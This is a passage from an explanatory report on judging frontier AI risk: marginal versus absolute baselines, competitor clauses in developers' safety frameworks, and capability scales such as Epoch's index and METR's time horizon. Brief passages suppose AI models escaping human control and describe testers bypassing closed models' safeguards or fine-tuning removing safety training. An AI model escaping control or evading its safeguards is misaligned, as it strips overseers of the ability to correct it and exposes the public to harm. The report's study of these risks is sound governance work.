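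Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether the ranking was stable. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and falls as more pairs swap places. Adding random errors of about five percentage points to every benchmark score gave a tau of 0.91, so about 4% of the pairs changed order. Dropping any one benchmark had a similar effect.

Some decisions at the cut-off are less stable. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have passed the cut-off with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond. An error of that size would hardly change the overall ranking, but it could determine whether Mistral was subject to the EU's heaviest duties.

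Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their study is a proof of concept with many known failures, and that it is still not clear what the combined score means. They also don't claim that their method is suitable for deciding which models have systemic risk under the Act. Other studies have found between one and three main factors behind benchmark results, and the number can change with the models and tests used.

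A more basic problem is that the method can miss new dangers. PCA's first component captures differences that run through many models and tests, so a skill that only one model has will barely affect it. The combined score can help an evaluator choose which existing models to use as a baseline, but the evaluator still has to compare the new model with them one skill at a time.

### How many models, and from what date?

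One reference model is rarely enough, because different models lead on different tests. In the trial, o3-mini had the highest combined score, but o1-preview beat it on GPQA-diamond, 72% to 66%. A new model that scored 69% would look like an advance if o3-mini were the only baseline. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by comparing the new model with the best existing result on each test. However, the best result is more likely to be partly luck as they add more models, so they should run the leading model again before relying on its score.

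People can also use several models together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites evidence that models with different strengths can do more harm in combination than any one of them can alone. If one existing model plans well and another writes good code, someone with both may already be able to do a job that neither model can finish by itself. If the baseline includes only what each model can do by itself, a new model that does the whole job would look more novel than it is.

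The evaluator should also freeze the list of baseline models before testing starts. Suppose testing starts on 1 March, a competitor releases a better model on 20 March, and the developer plans its own release for 10 April. If the developer can swap in the competitor's model whenever it likes, it can wait for a baseline that makes its own model look ordinary. The evaluator should report the comparison with the original list whatever the result, and add the comparison with the competitor's new model separately.

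Evaluators should also record the exact version of each model, because companies update models without renaming them. Hobbhahn and colleagues give dated versions of o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but list GPT-4o, their reference model, without a date. Another evaluator might therefore use a different version of GPT-4o and get a different cut-off.

### Missing scores

Benchmark tables usually have gaps because nobody has run every model on every test. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps with PCA, which estimates a missing score from the model's other results and the pattern among the remaining models. They don't mark which scores are estimates, but some look suspicious. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, is listed at only 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, where GPT-4o has 48%. It also has the same GPQA-diamond score as the larger Llama 2 13B.

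Even when the estimates are more plausible, this technique is a poor choice for a comparison meant to detect something new. It assumes that a model's unknown abilities follow the usual pattern, but the evaluator is trying to find out whether any of them don't. The evaluator should run the missing test, or leave that benchmark out of the comparison and say so.

### Safeguards on or off?

To compare what two models can do, evaluators should switch off the safeguards on both, or one model's refusals will look like inability. To find out what a release would change for the public, they should test each model in the form people can get. For a closed model, that means leaving its safeguards on and having testers try to get round them. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced user could get out of it with further training, because training on a few harmful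 examples can be enough to undo its safety training.

Whether a new model adds risk can depend on whether the baseline model is tested with its safeguards on or off. Suppose the best closed model can do 60% of the tasks on a test of hazardous skills with its safeguards off, but skilled testers get it to do only 10% with them on. A new open-weight model that does 45% is less capable than the closed model, but its release would raise the share of tasks people can get a model to do from 10% to 45%.

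Tse and colleagues partly account for this by saying that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. But they also recommend the lightest checks for open-weight models well below the closed frontier, and the model in this example might be one. Its closest alternatives for this purpose are other open-weight models and whatever capabilities people can get from closed models by bypassing their safeguards.

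### Can every release look safe while the total risk grows?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses a definition of marginal risk from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, in which the baseline is what is already within reach. Much of the dispute is about whether that baseline should include recently released AI models.

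Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' safety policies and found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because every release can then look safe even as the models together become unacceptably dangerous.

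Suppose a rule lets each new leading model carry up to 10% more risk than the previous one. If each increase is the full 10%, the risk more than doubles after eight changes of leading model and is about five times as high after 17 (1.1¹⁷ ≈ 5.05). If the first model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster in a year, the model leading after 17 changes would have a chance of about 1 in 200, without any company breaking the rule.

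This counts only the latest leader and leaves out the older models. If all 18 stayed in use and their risks added up, the total would be about 46 times the risk of the first. Risks from misuse overlap, so the real total would probably be lower. Companies could also speed up the growth by releasing models more often, because a 61% increase that would break the rule in one release would be allowed if it were spread over five.

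The fivefold figure assumes that every leader uses its whole allowance and that society's defences stay the same. With an allowance of 2%, the risk would rise by only 40% over 17 changes. If better defences cut the risk by 10% between releases, they would cancel out the 10% allowance. So the rule doesn't limit the total risk, but whether the total actually rises depends on how quickly defences improve. Tse and colleagues support marginal comparisons but warn that small increases can compound over successive releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* is more critical of them, particularly for open-weight models, and calls it bad policy to make a release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one.

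### What companies' policies say about competitors

Some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor does. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Before making a similar change, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released such a model and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.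 Google DeepMind said it might relax its protection against theft if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon referred more generally to available models or tools.

Meta's wording was the most permissive in one respect, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could say that the catastrophe would have been possible without its own, and neither model would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal problem, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine was necessary to cause it, but some courts would hold all five liable.

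These clauses may have changed since, so a reader who wants to know what a company promises today would need to check the current text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts of the revisions didn't properly identify 64% of the material changes. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the data independently.

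Williams and colleagues point out that a competitor clause leaves the total risk unchanged only if malicious users know about the competitor's dangerous model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. If they know only the more famous company's model, weakening that model's safeguards could give them their first real help. Other harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second one with the same fault will harm more people.

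The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If a second model can do nothing that the first couldn't, but each independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from the first model alone.

A company would also need to know what its competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. This would be hard, since even when Anthropic released its own Claude Opus 4, it couldn't say for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for letting it justify a release by how much risk the release adds relative to competitors.

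### The case for and against marginal risk

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a reason to release a model. They argue that a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly is no more acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. If developers together create an intolerable risk, they should all stop, and a rule that lets each one justify its releases by pointing to the others makes it harder for them to agree to stop.

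This objection has some force because a developer's marginal share of the risk looks smallest when the total risk is highest. Suppose three developers each have an independent 60% chance of causing the same irreversible disaster. The chance that it happens is 93.6%. Without one of them it would be 84%, so each can truthfully say that it adds less than ten percentage points. If each had a 1% chance instead, the total would be just under 3%, and each would account for about a third of it.

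Defenders of marginal comparison reply that it isolates what a release changes, which is all the release decision can affect. If a free model already writes a certain kind of malware, withholding another model that writes it equally well may protect few people. Absolute risk is also hard to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the right answers, for example because the outcome won't be known for years.

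*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a comparison in which a person working with an AI system and a pair of people each assessed 200 made-up bids for a contract. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI system, so the researchers concluded that the AI-assisted process was no worse. But 0.2% of 200 bids is less than half a bid. Consistency is also only a proxy for correctness, since two assessors can agree and both be wrong. The comparison avoids measuring the absolute quality of the decisions, but if the old process was bad, the new one could be no worse and still be bad.

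Cybercrime gives better support to the defenders. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use an estimate that it would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model added 1%, or $5 billion, nobody could detect it by comparing two such totals. Their method is to estimate the addition separately for each type of attack:

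added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. This is a marginal calculation, but its baseline is a world without AI. That baseline can't include harm from earlier models, so Alaga and Chen's objection doesn't apply.

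*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It argues that the increase must be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is more tentative about the choice of baseline. If companies may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

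For some dangers, marginal and absolute risk are the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models and notes that loss of control has no such baseline. No AI system could escape human control if none existed, so all of the risk is marginal.

### The rule for European transport

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is a marginal comparison, but it allows no increase in risk, so risk can't build up from one system to the next. If each new system is 5% safer than the last, the risk falls by more than half over 17 replacements.

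Applied to AI, the rule would forbid the 10% steps in the earlier example. But the total risk could still grow, because a new AI model is often used alongside older ones, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. Two models with the same risk can be more dangerous than one, as the loss-of-control example shows. Railways also have accident records that show how safe the existing system is, but a frontier model released six months ago has almost none.

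GAMAB doesn't support competitor clauses either. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a rival's passengers had died. They do know of similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already study may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision, which AI developers mostly lack.

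### Fixing the baseline, reporting two, or capping the total

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before modern AI. If the limit is 10% above the 2023 risk, seventeen new leading models can't raise the risk to five times the 2023 level, because each faces the same limit. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before it considered safeguards.

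The Forum also gives arguments against this approach. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that kept to the old standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. The approach is also hard to carry out, because a test of what people can do without AI needs volunteers who don't use it, and search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Some of the evidence would have to come from old studies, or from experiments that limit volunteers to selected websites.

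Developers could also report two comparisons, one with the previous model and one with the internet alone. Alaga and Chen ask them to make clear which kind of baseline they use, and reporting both would go further. Suppose 10% of volunteers can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 28% can with last year's model and 30% can with the new one. A company that reported only the gain over last year's model would report two percentage points, while the gain over the internet alone is 20. If the next five models each added two points, the first figure would stay at two and the second would reach 30.

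This is the easiest remedy to adopt, since it needs only one more group of volunteers. It would reveal a gradual rise in risk but wouldn't stop it, because a company could publish both numbers and release the model anyway. Someone still has to decide how large a gain over the pre-AI baseline is acceptable.

A ceiling on total risk would settle that question. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that limits how much each component of an AI system may add to the harm expected over a given period. The paper treats risk as changing with data, computing power and conditions of use, so a model could exceed its budget after release even if the model itself did not change.

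If there were a ceiling for the whole industry, someone would also have to divide the allowance among companies. If five companies each received a fifth, a sixth could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares. If the allowance went to whoever released a model first, companies would have a reason to hurry.

The measurements aren't ready either. Anterola and colleagues could produce only illustrative figures for cyberattacks, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it reviewed below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could check.

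For now, evaluators can compare a new model with recent models to find out what it adds, and with a fixed pre-AI baseline to judge whether the accumulated risk is acceptable. The limit on that risk should be set before a model approaches it. Bommasani and colleagues warn in their California report that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. A baseline that has already risen with several generations of models would be difficult to lower.

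## How is a capability jump measured?

Once evaluators have chosen a baseline, they have to work out how far ahead of it the new model is, and whether that lead is larger than they should have expected. They need a scale that works for models from different years and a trend along that scale, and raw test scores provide neither.

Evaluators can't directly compare percentage scores from different tests, because gaining a percentage point can take much more ability on one test than on another. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model at 140 on Epoch's ability scale should get about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. The same 10-point gain in ability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and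 47 on ARC-AGI, so an evaluator who ran only ARC-AGI might report a jump that an evaluator using WeirdML wouldn't see.

Even within a single test, the same percentage-point gain can require different gains in ability. On ARC-AGI, Epoch's formula implies that a model needs about 2 more points of ability to go from 50% to 60%, but about 12 more to go from 89% to 99%.

Averaging several tests doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which tests are included. According to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of AI models twice within about a week in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version and by 57 to 55 on the second, and the two tied at 53 on the third. Neither model had changed, but the firm had dropped a saturated science test and added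 several new ones. The difference between a later model's score and Fable's original 66 would therefore reflect these revisions as well as differences between the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that evaluators can compare two models that never took the same test. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind paid for. It uses the standard formula from the theory of testing, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task:

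score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is again the S-shaped logistic curve. A model should score 50% when C equals D, and the slope, α, controls how quickly scores change around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs only slightly more capability to do most of them.

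Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

An evaluator can compare two models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0, and model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Model B then takes a harder test, also with slope 1, and scores 27%. By the formula, that test has difficulty 3. If model C scores 73% on the harder test, its capability is 4. C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, even though they have no test in common.

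In practice, the slope of the harder test is also unknown, and estimating it requires results from several models. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The formula's predictions would stay the same if someone added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

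Epoch AI has since replaced this fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model. Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their scores, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Neither fit uses release dates or computing power. This helps in looking for jumps, because a method that assumed steady progress would tend to smooth them out.

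The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The formula predicts scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models do better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tend to show the reverse.

The method also uses average scores instead of results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice without adding any new evidence. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to 0 on them.

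The choice of benchmarks has a fairly small effect on the estimated overall pace of improvement. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks. The leading models' median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But all these subsets came from a collection that leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the check can't show what rate a very different collection would give.

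### METR's time horizon

METR uses people instead of other models to determine how hard a task is. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

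Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take much less or much more time than that.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is the length of task the model completes four times out of five:

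h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

A jump can appear at one of these points and not the other. Suppose an older model and a newer one both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but β is 0.6 for the older model and 1.2 for the newer one. Their 80% horizons are about 24 and 54 minutes. An evaluator who looked only at the 50% point would find no progress, although the newer model can do tasks more than twice as long with 80% reliability. The 80% point matters more when a failure would have serious consequences for the user, and the 50% point may matter more when the user can just try again.

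The logarithms mean that progress on this measure is a matter of doublings. Going from five minutes to ten counts as much as going from five hours to ten. Evaluators usually describe the trend by its doubling time, and can convert a model's lead into months:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(measured horizon ÷ expected horizon)

If the trend predicts a time horizon of four hours and a model reaches eight, the model is one doubling ahead. That puts it four months ahead of the trend if horizons have been doubling every four months, or seven months ahead if they have been doubling every seven.

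METR's scale is easier to picture than Epoch's, but it needs human volunteers and new long tasks as models improve, and its readings become unreliable near the longest tasks in the set. The two scales agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. This agreement is some evidence that both scales track a real ability, but it's weaker than it looks because scores on both rise over time and many of the tests involve programming or reasoning.

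### A jump in years of progress

Once there is a scale, an evaluator can express a jump as the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. The research project AI Impacts used this method in *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) to look for sudden advances in the history of technology. It found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one metric. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight.

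The calculation needs the previous trend, the date and the new model's score:

years ahead = (new score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ points of progress per year

Whether a score gain counts as a jump depends on the earlier trend, as OpenAI's o1-preview shows. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 scores 125.8 (released 14 March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (20 June 2024) and o1-preview 135.9 (12 September 2024). The score rose 4.2 points in the 1.27 years between the first two models, or 3.3 points a year, and then 5.9 points in the next 12 weeks. At the earlier pace, 5.9 points would have taken 1.8 years.

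Epoch later measured a pace of about 15 points a year from April 2024. At that pace, the same 5.9 points would take less than five months. A middle choice is the pace before April 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line through all the leading models from that period and found that progress was about half as fast as it was afterwards, or roughly 8 points a year on the published scale.

| Assumed pace | Time that 5.9 points would take | Lead over the trend after 12 weeks |
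|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.8 years | about 19 months |
| 8 points a year (all leading models before April 2024) | about 9 months | about 6 months |
| 15 points a year (from April 2024) | under 5 months | about 2 months |

The last column assumes that each trend line passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first row shows o1-preview as a very large jump, while the last row shows it as hardly a jump.

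The first trend is the least reliable because it rests on two models. It also starts with GPT-4, and if GPT-4 was more capable than expected for its time, the pace that followed would look unusually slow. If Epoch AI lowered GPT-4's score by one point, the 1.8-year figure would fall to about 1.4. Such shifts happen, even for models with no new results, because Epoch AI refits all its scores together as new results arrive.

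The last trend's faster pace is based partly on models released after o1-preview, so an evaluator in September 2024 could not have used it. The defensible choice at the time was the middle trend, a line through many earlier models, fixed before the new model's results came in. A developer who chose the trend afterwards could report the same results as either a breakthrough or ordinary progress.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to selected partners for security work. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. On this score, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

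Given the intervals, both models were probably ahead of the trend, but Mythos Preview's lead might have been anywhere from about three months to more than a year. Some of the public disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview, since an earlier internal version had scored about the same as GPT-5.5. A claim about a jump should therefore specify the model version, the trend and the interval.

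### A single jump or faster progress

A model can be ahead of the trend because of a single advance, after which progress continues at the old pace, or it can be the first sign that progress has sped up. The difference matters for safety planning. If a model is eight months ahead and the pace stays the same, its successors will also be about eight months ahead. If the pace has doubled, the lead will grow by a month every month.

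The first model to exceed a trend can't show whether it is an isolated break or the start of a new trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem when it tracked the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or a new trend. The February estimate used an 80% success rate and limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the doubling time could differ with a higher token limit.

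Revising the doubling time changes the standard for every later model. The length of task should grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A 5.9-fold increase in a year would therefore match the newer trend but represent 20 months of progress on the older one.

Ho and colleagues tested a way of detecting acceleration automatically. They fit two straight lines to the scores of leading models, let the computer choose the date at which the lines meet, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. They count a ratio above a chosen cut-off as an acceleration. On the real data, the lines met in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 just missed their cut-off of 2, but a near-doubling in pace is still worth investigating. METR's data also fit an acceleration during 2024, when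 the doubling time of the time horizon it measures may have fallen from seven months to four.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data. With realistic noise, it detected a doubling in pace within two or three months if all models sped up. But in data generated with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered.

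A single alarm is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. Suppose progress has really accelerated in 100 of 1,000 situations, and the method detects all of them but also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other 900. It would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so only about 23% of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

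Anthropic used the slope of such an index in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, to look for acceleration. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced the index when it evaluated Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and combined internal and external benchmarks. One reason to monitor the slope is that AI systems might speed up AI research, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Models may be less likely to have seen internal benchmarks in training, but outsiders can't easily check a slope that depends on them.

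A slope can also mislead when there are few models. Suppose three models appear at four-month intervals, each scoring 5 points above the last, and a fourth appears four months later, scoring 12.5 points above the third. A straight line through the first three rises by 15 points a year, while a least-squares line through all four rises by nearly 22. Progress seems to have sped up by 45%, but the whole increase comes from one model that is six months ahead of the earlier trend. Evaluators can check for this by refitting the line without the newest model and by waiting for the next one, though a developer deciding on a release may not have time to wait.

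The index alone also can't show why its slope became steeper. More computing power, a new training method or a larger research staff would have the same effect on it as AI that improves AI. Identifying the cause requires evidence on how the developer did its research.

### The Capability Surge Index

These methods follow the best models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference that July, proposes a measure for the whole industry. The measure borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, regulators watch how far lending has grown relative to the economy and can require banks to hold more capital in a boom.

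The proposed Capability Surge Index would follow the recent rate of change in "effective compute-at-risk" across the leading companies. For each model this quantity is:

ECAR = C × A × R

In the index, C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. Two faster signals would supplement the index: whether models cross preset thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how quickly models improve on standard tests of autonomous work.

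If the total for the leading companies had been rising by 10% a quarter and then rose by 30%, the proposal would require a public coordinator to explain openly whether it was tightening controls, for example by requiring more testing and independent audits or slower deployment. The coordinator would keep its discretion, and Mehta gives no number at which controls would tighten automatically. If progress later slowed, the controls could relax. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot for the models that companies use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

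The index can miss a gain in autonomy because it scores a model's autonomy, A, against the company's most autonomous model. Suppose that model has an A of 1, and its successor uses the same computing power and has the same reach but can work unaided for twice as long. The successor becomes the new standard, so it also gets an A of 1, and its ECAR is the same as its predecessor's. The supplementary tests might detect the improvement, but the main index was supposed to do that.

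Mehta also acknowledges that the index can't distinguish a true acceleration from a race between companies or an idea spreading among them. The paper includes no experiments, and the reporting system needed to calculate the index doesn't exist yet. For now, the index is best understood as a proposal to agree in advance on what would prompt a public decision.

### Are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

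A jump in test results may come from how evaluators score the test. Researchers have argued about this since Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost everything wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

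In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities came from strict scoring. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right, one that improves from no correct digits to most of them still scores zero. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly. In a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps in ability appeared under two scoring rules. The researchers also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

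A job in which every step has to succeed has the same effect. With ten independent steps, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the success rate on each step of a ten-step job improves from 80% to 95%, the share of jobs finished rises from 11% to 60%. An evaluator who scored each step would correctly report a gain of 15 percentage points, while one who scored only finished jobs would correctly report a gain of 49. The jump in finished jobs is less surprising to an evaluator who has also recorded the gain on each step, so it is worth scoring the steps even when only the finished job matters.

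A better metric may not always make progress predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) examines multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the right option 40% and three wrong options 20% each, it answers correctly. If it gives the right option 40% and one wrong option 45%, it answers incorrectly. A forecast based only on the right option's probability can fail because that probability is the same in both cases.

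*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) identifies another source of false jumps. Some developers train their models on the kind of task that a benchmark contains, without using its actual questions. Those models can then seem to have a general ability that other models of the same size lack. The paper's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before testing it. As models got more of this training, apparent cases of emergence gradually disappeared. A higher benchmark score may therefore not reflect a general advance. But if this training reveals an ability that was easy to bring out, an older model that hasn't had the training is a poor baseline for a safety evaluation.

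To check for a related problem in their index, Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with their abilities on benchmarks that no leading developer reports. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test can't rule out a modest effect.

A scale like Epoch's removes part of the distortion that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described. If strict scoring makes results rise abruptly, the benchmark gets a steep slope, and a large gain in percentage points counts as a smaller gain in ability. Even so, the pace of progress changed in 2024, and Mythos Preview was ahead of trend on a scale built this way. Scoring rules can explain why an ability seems to appear suddenly on one test, but they are a less convincing explanation when a model pulls ahead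 on many tests with different slopes. Those tests could still share other faults.

### How smooth progress can have abrupt effects

Even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, the consequences may change abruptly. People often use a tool only if it is worth the trouble, and a small improvement can make it worthwhile.

Suppose a fraudster gains $10,000 from each successful attempt at a ten-step scheme and loses $5,000 from each failure. The scheme is profitable on average only if more than a third of attempts succeed. With a model that gets each step right 89% of the time, 31% of attempts succeed and the fraudster loses an average of about $320 per attempt. At 90% per step, 35% succeed and the average attempt earns about $230. An improvement of one percentage point per step could therefore lead many people to try a scheme that nobody tried before. On a benchmark that scored individual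 steps, the same improvement could easily be mistaken for noise.

The table assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is a simplification. A model that notices and corrects its errors will finish more often than the table indicates, and one that builds on an early mistake may have more trouble with every later step. Either behavior can make the practical effect more or less abrupt than the per-step rates imply, so evaluators have to run at least some complete jobs.

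A missing skill can have a similar effect. If a job requires four skills and a model has three, steady progress on the fourth may make no practical difference until the model is good enough at it to do the whole job. Releases also cause jumps, because a model can improve gradually in training but the public gets all of the improvement on the day of release. Even if a jump is called an artefact of the metric, it is therefore worth finding out which gradual improvement produced it, because evaluators can track that improvement and may see the next practical change coming.

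### What a single index hides

Like other combined scores, a general index can miss a single dangerous skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

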